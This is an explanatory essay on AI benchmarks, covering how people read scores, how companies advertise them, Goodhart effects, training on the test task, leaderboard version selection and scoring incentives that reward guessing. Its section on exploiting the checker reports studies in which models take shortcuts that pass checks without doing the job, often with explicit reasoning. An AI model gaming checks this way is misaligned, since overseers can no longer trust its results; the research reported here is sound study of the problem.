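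They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' estimates of the chance of success were about 6.5 points lower for a person and about 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. But how hard people found a problem made no real difference to ChatGPT's results, so participants knew that ChatGPT differed from a person but underestimated how much. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

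This can lead to bad decisions even after practice. In another experiment, participants assigned problems either to people or to an AI. On one set, people got 78 percent right and the AI got 66. On the other, people got 23 percent right and the AI again got 66. The best plan is to assign the first set to people and the second to the AI, which gets 72 percent right on average, compared with 66 for giving everything to the AI. After 60 practice decisions with feedback, 34 percent of participants still gave everything to the AI when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

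Dreyfuss and Raux also tested parents' reactions to Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice on pregnancy and raising children. Dewey is usually helpful but sometimes answers the wrong question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on which baby food is best. Both answers are useless, and neither would add to a simple count of correct answers, but the one about baby food seems stupider. About 900 parents saw useless answers that other parents had rated as either reasonable or unreasonable mistakes. Afterwards, 49 percent of those who saw reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw unreasonable ones.

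A more recent experiment complicates these results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of its results and bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

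Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. But easy errors did lower participants' general expectations of AI more, such as whether it would make them more productive. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange mistakes if the pattern is easy to learn, as it was here.

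The bids also responded weakly to the error rate. Someone who cared only about average winnings should have bid up to 45 cents if they expected the tool to keep succeeding 90 percent of the time, and up to 25 cents if they expected 50 percent. The actual bids differed by 6 cents instead of 20. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI.

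### From one question to another

People also have to guess how a model will do on questions unlike the ones they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, most of them from MMLU. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change it. They collected 18,972 examples.

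The results explain why a better score doesn't guarantee better results in use. Let t(x) be 1 if a model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

score on a fixed test = Σ p(x) t(x)

success rate in use = Σ h(x) t(x)

where p(x) is the question's share of the test, and h(x) is its share of the questions that people choose to give the model. Since people choose according to what they have seen the model do, a better model may get questions that suit it less.

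Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user has ten questions of each kind. She sees that A can do only arithmetic, so she gives it just those ten questions and gets ten right answers. After watching B solve an advanced problem, she gives it all 30 and gets 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones. B would do at least as well as A on any fixed test, and it gave her twice as many right answers. But if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, she would have been better off with A.

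Vafa and colleagues used their data to predict which questions people would give to real models. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when mistakes had serious ones, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people became overconfident about them after a short interaction. The researchers calculated this from people's stated beliefs, so they did not measure how often people have actually relied on GPT-4 too much.

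People seem to assume that different abilities go together, much as Spearman did when he proposed a general factor. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. The people who gave everything to the AI in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment may have made the same assumption. Vafa and colleagues' participants were more cautious about generalising, perhaps because the subject matter was so varied. Still, none of these people needed an index of AI capabilities to think of competence as one quantity, and the creators of such indexes may have started with the same assumption.

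### People who use benchmarks at work

Members of the public may be easier to influence than people who work with benchmarks. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or related jobs, and three in policy.

All of them used benchmarks to compare models, and a bad score tended to have more influence than a good one. One research engineer said that a very bad score could be a "hammer blow" to a project. Researchers generally accepted a better score as progress. One said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher", and another said that a paper had to beat the benchmark to get published.

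People who worked on products were more sceptical. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark, and he thought many of MMLU's questions were irrelevant or wrong. Another interviewee got nervous when colleagues cited a benchmark score as evidence that a model was ready to launch. An engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. One chief technology officer had found no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, so his staff inspected the outputs themselves.

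The interviewees did not object to all metrics. Those who worked on speech recognition were satisfied with the word error rate, because counting wrong words is close to measuring what users care about. They knew what they wanted their product to do and judged the metric by that. This is evidence against the idea that scores define competence for the people who use them, and it agrees with the older interviews, in which researchers distinguished solving a dataset from solving the problem behind it.

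But what people say in interviews may not match what they do. Someone can sincerely distrust benchmarks and still judge a model's answers more generously after seeing a high score. The sample was also small and mostly male, and the researchers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and recommendations. None of the experiments above set out to test AI developers or researchers, so repeating Yin and colleagues' experiment with developers would help fill this gap.

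### What benchmark papers define

Researchers who thought of an ability as nothing more than a score would have little reason to define it separately. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were trying to measure. But the reviewers considered 48 percent of those definitions contested, so about 41 percent of all the articles had a widely accepted definition.

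Just over half of the articles (53.4 percent) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. This figure covers the benchmark as a whole, both tasks and metric. Exact matching was by far the most common metric. About 81 percent of the articles used it for at least some scoring, and 41 percent used nothing else. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

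A good definition of what a benchmark tests doesn't prevent people from reading too much into a score. The paper introducing GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, describes it as a test of arithmetic word problems, which are useful for studying informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They would like a clearer explanation of how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general, since people sometimes interpret the scores as a measure of it.

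A missing definition is also weak evidence of what a researcher believes. Someone who tests whether a program can find its way around a map may think the ability is too obvious to define. But if a benchmark is supposed to measure "reasoning", the most common subject in the review, and nobody defines the word, readers can infer its meaning from little besides the questions and scores.

The review has some weaknesses. Two experts reading the same article agreed only moderately, with an average of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The conference proceedings also leave out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

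### What companies advertise

Company announcements reach more people than conference papers do. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and recorded all 231 benchmarks they mentioned. They classified each benchmark by what its creators claimed to measure, to compare this with the companies' descriptions. One researcher did the classification, and the others reviewed it.

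Most of the benchmarks (63.2 percent) were used by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in the announcement of just one model. Even the most popular, a set of mathematics competition problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Someone comparing two new models may therefore find few scores in common.

Companies may be choosing tests that make their models look good, but there are also innocent explanations. Some of the models produce pictures, sound or video, so they need different tests from models that only produce text. More than a quarter of the benchmarks were published in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. The 63.2 percent figure reflects how hard the models are to compare, but it doesn't measure how often companies hid bad results.

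Companies presented the same benchmark as a test of different abilities. LiveCodeBench was the third most popular benchmark. Its creators describe it as a test of "code capabilities", but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes presented it as a test of reasoning. xAI first called it a test of coding and later a test of "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies for the other benchmarks.

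About three quarters of the announcements included at least one of five popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. These benchmarks are less general than they sound. GPQA Diamond consists entirely of chemistry, physics and biology, and 41 percent of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics. Baack and colleagues combined the questions from all five and found that 30.4 percent were in natural science and mathematics. Adding engineering, technology, health and medicine brings the total to about 54 percent. The humanities and social sciences make up 18.8 percent, and art and design 3.1 percent.

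All five benchmarks also distinguish knowledge from reasoning without defining the difference. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are meant to contain questions that a simple internet search can't answer. Baack and colleagues object that a fact can be hard to find without requiring any difficult reasoning.

### When the idea chooses the metric

The names developers gave to LiveCodeBench suggest that they disagree about what it measures, which we would not expect if the benchmark supplied their idea of competence. Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks as "narrative devices", choosing and describing them to fit the story they want to tell about their products. Companies also fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to evaluate their own models, and OpenAI alone used ten of its own.

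Criticism of a benchmark's quality also seems to have little effect on whether companies use it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60 percent of the announcements that mentioned the benchmark appeared after this estimate. A company that wanted the most accurate chemistry test would have hesitated to use it, but the benchmark was still useful for showing that a model was at the frontier.

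For some benchmarks, the idea of competence clearly came first. The papers introducing MMMU and MMLU-Pro, two of the five general tests, say they aim to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can do. Both cite a framework by Morris and colleagues in which an "Expert AGI" performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. According to Baack and colleagues, the framework is vague about how to measure this. The two benchmarks try to measure it with hard questions from many academic subjects. By Gigerenzer's test of timing, this idea of competence can't have come from the benchmarks, because it existed before them.

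But it may have come from earlier tests. A percentile makes sense only if somebody has scored the skilled adults, so Morris and colleagues' definition already treats competence as something a test could rank. Ideas from testing may have shaped the concept of AGI, which then shaped new tests. The evidence from announcements can't settle this because it covers only one year. The labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. Programming requires reasoning, so calling LiveCodeBench a reasoning test isn't false, and a table heading in an announcement may reflect marketing more than what the engineers believe.

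*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and found evidence that commercial and competitive pressures affect which benchmarks people create and use, and that benchmarks in turn affect how developers train their models. Laws can also give a benchmark influence that doesn't depend on belief. The European Union's AI Act provides for the use of benchmarks in deciding which general-purpose models have "high-impact capabilities", so a company's legal duties could depend partly on a score that nobody at the company considers a good measure of those capabilities.

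The direction of influence may also differ between a company and its readers. The company can decide what to say about a model and then look for a suitable benchmark, but readers of the announcement see only the benchmark's name and the score. Yin and colleagues' experiment suggests that the score will affect how much readers trust the model. To find out whether it also changes their idea of general intelligence, researchers could show one group a "general intelligence" score from science exams and another group a score from office work. They could then ask both groups which of two new systems is more generally intelligent, one that is better at chemistry or one that is better at organising a conference. If the groups gave different answers, the benchmark would have changed their idea of general intelligence.

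## What happens when systems are trained on the score?

A company can advertise whichever benchmark makes its model look best, but it can also train the model to score higher on a benchmark. The score may then rise because the model has improved at the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, or because it has improved at something else that earns marks.

### From a metric to a model

The most direct way to train on a metric is to make it the training objective, the quantity that training tries to increase or reduce. Language models are first trained this way, in a stage called pre-training, which reduces their log loss on a very large collection of text.

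Marks for right answers are harder to use in this way, because a mark of 0 doesn't indicate which small adjustment would have turned it into a 1. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a program can check the answers, as it can with sums and computer code, the result can serve as the reward. For other tasks, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. Its predictions serve as the reward.

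A metric can also influence a model without being used as a reward in training. Developers may choose training text because models trained on similar text did well on a benchmark, or they may train several versions of a model and release the one with the best score. Either way, the released model is the result of a search for high scores, even if nothing in its training referred to the benchmark.

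### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. A later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." BLEU, for example, scores a translation by the phrases it shares with a reference translation. Among translators who have never heard of BLEU, those who share more phrases with the reference may well be better. But once a developer rewards a system for shared phrases, the system can match more of them by using stock expressions, and the score becomes a worse guide to quality.

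In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models. Paying people to judge the huge number of answers required would have cost too much, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its judgements as correct by definition. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. These smaller models were proxies for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for people.

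The researchers then looked for answers that a proxy rated highly, and checked them with the gold model. They either trained the language model with reinforcement learning or used best-of-*n*, in which the unchanged model writes *n* answers to each question and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

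Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores. Let *d* be how far the answers have moved from what the original model would typically write (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Then

best-of-*n*: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

where α is roughly how fast the answers improve at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation counts against them. For best-of-*n*, *d* depends only on the number of answers:

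d² = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. These values are invented, but they show the shape of the curve:

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

With these values, using the proxy to choose from 22,000 answers would yield a worse answer, on average, than using it to choose from ten. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000 before seeing them.

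Luck explains part of the effect. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus a random error, the answers with the highest scores tend to have lucky errors. When quality and error vary equally and both follow bell curves, we should expect an answer that scores two points above average to be only one point better than average. But under these assumptions, a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of luck can't explain why the gold score fell. A more likely cause is that the proxy learned from ordinary answers and misjudges the unusual ones that heavy optimisation finds. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the word "overoptimization" for this later stage, where more proxy reward means less true reward, and calls it an extreme form of Goodhart's law.

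Proxies gave better results when they were larger and trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they did little better than chance. A larger language model didn't reduce the problem, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

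The gold model is easier to optimise for than people are, because it always ranks the same pair of answers the same way, whereas people disagree with one another and change their minds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall from over-optimisation in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and one of Gao and colleagues' formulas fitted those results too. That study used GPT-4 as the judge, so it doesn't show how people would have rated the answers.

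### Exploiting the checker

A program that checks answers, such as sums, tests only what its author thought of, though it seems harder to fool than a model that predicts what people like. A model in training may therefore come across answers that pass without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is also why METR had to give three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

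*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models from four companies on multi-step tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a check. The models exploited shortcuts in between 0 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 13.9 percent (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) of attempts. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, which exploited shortcuts in only 0.6 percent of attempts. When models exploited a shortcut, their written reasoning included an explicit rationale 72 percent of the time, so the shortcuts were often not accidents.

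Of these results, the comparison between the two DeepSeek models comes closest to testing what training does, but it covers only one pair. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls it suggestive and warns against combining rates from different studies, because the rates depend on the tasks and on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and R1-Zero differ in much more than the amount of reinforcement learning they received, so we can't attribute the gap between them to reinforcement learning.

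How often models exploit loopholes also depends on the tasks they are given. When the researchers made simple changes to close loopholes, exploitation fell by 87.7 percent and the models completed as many tasks as before. On harder versions of the tasks, models that had hardly ever taken shortcuts took more of them. The researchers suggest that companies' later training suppresses reward hacking only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a low rate of reward hacking on easy tasks is weak evidence that the rate will be low on hard ones.

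Even counting these cases requires a scoring rule. A program that passes the tests the model can see but fails hidden ones may be an exploit or an honest attempt with a mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore has a monitor examine each program, and reports confirmed cheating as a share of the programs that passed the visible tests. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 40 pass the visible tests. If 10 of those 40 fail the hidden tests and the monitor confirms that 4 of them are cheating, the rate is 4 out of 40, or 10 percent. Dividing by all 100 programs would make incompetent models look honest, because a model that never passes a visible test would have a cheating rate of zero.

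### Training on the test task

Machine learning researchers agree that test questions shouldn't appear in the training data, but the questions can still get in by accident. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes how examples from a common source can end up in both the training and test data, and how a search for identical text can miss near-copies of test items.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied what they call training on the test task, which they don't consider cheating. For example, a developer who knows that a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions can train a model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. The model gets plenty of practice at that kind of task without ever seeing the test. The researchers compare this to athletes' preparations for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above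 sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude did better there. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

The researchers tested 56 models that had been pre-trained but had not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They compared models from before and after November 2023 because developers began reporting such practices around then. Qwen's developers, for example, included instructions and answers in the pre-training text, while Gemma's and Llama 3's developers chose their mixture of text by testing alternatives on benchmarks. For the same amount of pre-training computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the test of grade-school mathematics.

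Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same additional data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved far more than the newer ones, some of them from chance level, as we would expect if the newer models had already been trained on similar material.

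Another experiment changed the question format instead of the models. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't list the answer options. They score a model on which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on them. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with four listed options, a large lead appeared. The lead on MMLU disappeared when they tested it without listing the options. Memorised test questions can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable.

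The extra training also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. This supports Hardt's doubt that language model rankings are as dependable as the old ImageNet ones. Newer models had raised the best scores available for a given amount of computation, but after the extra training this apparent progress was only about a sixth as large.

The newer models did improve in ways that the adjusted scores leave out. Practising mathematics problems is a normal way to learn mathematics, and a model that solves more of them after practice is more useful to someone who needs them solved. The adjusted scores are better for a researcher who wants to know which model would score higher with equal preparation, or for a company that plans to train the model further anyway. The comparison also holds training computation fixed, so it misses reductions in model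 size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 roughly matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 after similar amounts of training computation, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run.

The results also bear on the dispute about emergence. Before the extra practice, older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 10²² computing operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as many. The original jump also appeared with the Brier score, so the choice of metric didn't fully explain it. Small models had failed partly because they had little experience with multiple-choice questions.

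### Keeping the best version

Choosing the best of several versions of a model resembles best-of-*n*, with models instead of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* investigated how companies did this on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two unnamed models. Several of its authors worked for Cohere, which submits models to the site, but much of their evidence came from public records.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and withdraw the ones they didn't want to release. Meta tested 27 there before it released Llama 4 in 2025. According to a later summary of the paper, Meta then made one model public, and it ranked second.

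Picking the highest-scoring version would raise the score even if all the versions were equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions each get a rating with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means winning only 53 percent of votes, but it can move a model up several places. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

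Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. That is correct, but a company that can withdraw the lower score benefits from this error. Arena's other objections are stronger. The paper used a simulation to estimate the benefit of private testing, and Arena pointed out that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model, because luck in testing does not carry over to new votes.

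Selection also has an effect that new votes don't remove, because the released version really does suit Arena's voters. Arena considers this a benefit, since it holds that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version voters like best may not be the best at law or at checking its facts. Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that Arena's first public response didn't address companies choosing their highest-scoring version.

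Companies that test on the site also see what its users ask, and can train on it. For the paper, researchers trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training data. The copies' win rates against a fixed rival on a set of difficult Arena questions were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a test made up of academic questions, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. Arena objected that a language model had judged the answers to the Arena questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's rating from human votes would have risen. It still shows that training on Arena data can double a model's score on Arena questions without improving its MMLU score.

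LMArena (2025), as the organisation was also known, has since changed some of its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, companies could still test several versions of a model before release and receive conversations from the tests, but LMArena would now mark a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes came in. This addresses scores that are high by luck, but not the selection of versions that suit voters' taste.

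### Why guessing pays

Scoring rules also affect whether a model should answer at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Some hallucinations come from pre-training. A model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text, but no pattern links a person's name to a birthday. The paper proves that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect a pre-trained model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be bad at predicting text, which is what pre-training rewards.

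Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the paper argues that it fails to do so because of how tests are usually marked. Accuracy scoring gives no marks for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so if a model assigns its best guess a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* marks for guessing and zero for abstaining. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365.

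Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) marks for a wrong answer, where *t* is a level of confidence that the question states. The expected mark for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the stated level. For a *t* of 0.75 the penalty is 3 marks. (The paper prints it as 2, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

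| Confidence in the answer | Expected mark without a penalty | Expected mark with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first outputs "I don't know" for the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 8 right. Without a penalty, the second model wins by 68 marks to 60, although it gives 32 wrong answers and the first gives none. With a penalty of one mark for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a *t* of 0.5, the first model wins by 60 to 36.

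Some exams for people already subtract marks for wrong answers, including several in India and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state how confident a model should be before it answers, because medicine and a pub quiz call for different levels of confidence. If the instructions omit the level, a cautious model can't adjust to it and will do well on some tests and badly on others.

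"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined how ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, treat uncertainty. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so admitting ignorance might still score lower than giving a partly wrong answer. Ten is a small sample, but the benchmarks came from prominent leaderboards, and the paper found that companies often report results on them.

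### Does the marking cause the guessing?

The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker who cares only about marks, but not that benchmark marking makes today's models guess. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has a reason to prefer an explanation that blames the tests. They also acknowledge research in which common kinds of training after the first stage reduced hallucinations, so such training doesn't always encourage guessing.

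There may be other causes too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, points out that people who compare answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A reward model learns this preference and passes it on to the model it is used to train. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not correct this.

Better evidence comes from changing the reward and observing the model. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the standard training reward for short factual questions gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or uncertain one, as the benchmarks do. The researchers trained the model Qwen3-8B with a reward that also gave a point for saying it was uncertain. The model had rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2 percent of questions in PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5 percent in GPQA, a science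 test. On the questions it still answered, its accuracy rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent on PopQA and from 49.4 to 60.9 percent on GPQA.

The model mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, so it evidently had some information about how reliable its answers were. The reward is crude, since a model could earn full marks by claiming uncertainty every time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the reward for "I don't know" and found that moderate values could substantially reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Both studies support the claim that models learn to guess or abstain depending on how developers score their answers. However, the studies changed the training reward, so it remains an inference that public benchmarks influence the rewards companies use.

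Kalai and colleagues discuss several limits of their proposal. It treats every wrong answer as equally bad, so getting a birthday wrong by a day counts the same as inventing a medical treatment. It divides replies into right, wrong and "I don't know", while people also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. A biography with one false date among fifty true statements doesn't fit well into any of the three categories. Letting a model search the internet doesn't remove the incentive to guess, which remains when the search finds nothing.

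There is little sign that benchmarks have changed. Two months after the proposal, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reported that the vast majority of evaluations still used right-or-wrong marking. But that was too soon for much to change. It also hardly counts as a separate survey, since the eight benchmarks it named were all among the ten that Kalai and colleagues had examined. The Qwen experiment shows why a single company might hesitate to go first. The retrained model made fewer false statements, but its overall accuracy fell slightly, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would have ranked it lower.

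## Can a score show competence in a system built to earn it?

Training can raise a score without improving the ability behind it, so a score alone doesn't show that a system is competent. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka explain what else an evaluator needs to know. They adopt an influential view from psychological testing, that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a test, not the test itself. Passing a written driving test, for example, may support the conclusion that someone knows the road signs, but not that they can park.

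Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion, and A is the set of assumptions that connect them. The more a conclusion claims, the more assumptions it needs.

### From a score to a claim

Suppose a translation system keeps the meaning of 80 percent of the sentences in a test. People might draw three conclusions from this, each bolder than the one before:

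| Conclusion | Conditions it adds |
|---|---|
| It would score about 80 percent on new sentences of the same kind | The test sentences are independent of the system; they are independent random draws from one population; there are enough of them |
| It would do about as well on other translation tests | Performance holds up on related problems and other material; the score is informative about scores under other reasonable metrics |
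| It is good at translation | The test captures what translation involves; the material covers the full range; the metric reflects success |

Even the most modest conclusion from a score can be wrong. With only ten test sentences, a system with a true success rate of 60 percent would get eight or more right about one time in six.

Training for the test threatens different conditions depending on how developers do it. If they train on the test sentences, the sentences are no longer independent of the system, and the first conclusion fails. Keeping the best of many versions also weakens independence, because developers use the test to choose that version. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that some dependence is tolerable, but it may make the margin of error much wider, so the evaluator may need many more test items.

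Practising a type of question instead puts the second conclusion at risk. A model that has practised multiple choice will probably do just as well on fresh multiple-choice questions, but in the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the newer models' lead disappeared when the same questions came without a list of options. Reward hacking undermines the third conclusion, which depends on the metric reflecting success. Training for a test can therefore undermine the conclusion people care about even when the narrowest one still holds.

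According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, an evaluator who makes claims about abilities such as reasoning also needs a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and a test that includes the kinds of behaviour the theory connects with it. Psychologists have struggled for decades to meet these conditions for human abilities.

Jo and Wilson argue that every score presupposes a theory of capability. To test how much the choice of theory matters, they gave seven open models eight tasks, with several wordings of each question, and analysed the same answers under four theories. One model, a version of Qwen, was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at a task about categories of words, so plain averaging gives it the same score on both. Under item response theory, its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

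The other two theories divided ability into separate skills. In one, recommending films depended on social reasoning, so models that did this badly received lower estimates of social reasoning. The other added a skill called world knowledge, which could explain the bad recommendations instead, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly. The answers alone don't show which estimate is right, and collecting more answers to the same questions wouldn't help much.

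Some developers would say they don't need a theory, because they use benchmarks only to see quickly whether a change has helped. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but point out that developers must still decide which differences between scores matter and which are noise. That decision causes trouble when someone else later cites the score as evidence of scientific progress.

### The circularity argument

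Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the ability as something separate from the test, which the test may capture well or badly. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that in AI the two do not stay separate. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark has to specify what counts as evidence of an ability, so it contains a theory of that ability, even if its makers never state one.
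2. People take success on the benchmark as evidence of the ability in general. Kalaitzidis calls this the transferability assumption.
3. Developers then optimise their systems for the benchmark's version of the ability.
4. Researchers keep the designs and definitions that suit the benchmark and drop the others, until they understand the ability as whatever the benchmark can detect.
5. This narrower understanding guides the next systems and the next benchmarks.

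He concludes that evaluation stops measuring an independent ability and starts to produce a version of it. The resulting systems succeed under the benchmark's conditions but may lack the mechanisms that the ability requires elsewhere. Researchers will see any failure as a technical problem that more data or training can solve, because their idea of the ability no longer includes what is missing.

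Kalaitzidis predicts that people will redefine an ability until it matches the score, whereas Goodhart's law assumes that the definition stays fixed while the score stops tracking the ability. Suppose a translation system learns to earn marks with stock phrases. Anyone who still thinks that a good translation keeps the meaning can see the gap between the system's score and its quality. But if people come to think that a good translation is one with the standard phrases, they will no longer see a gap.

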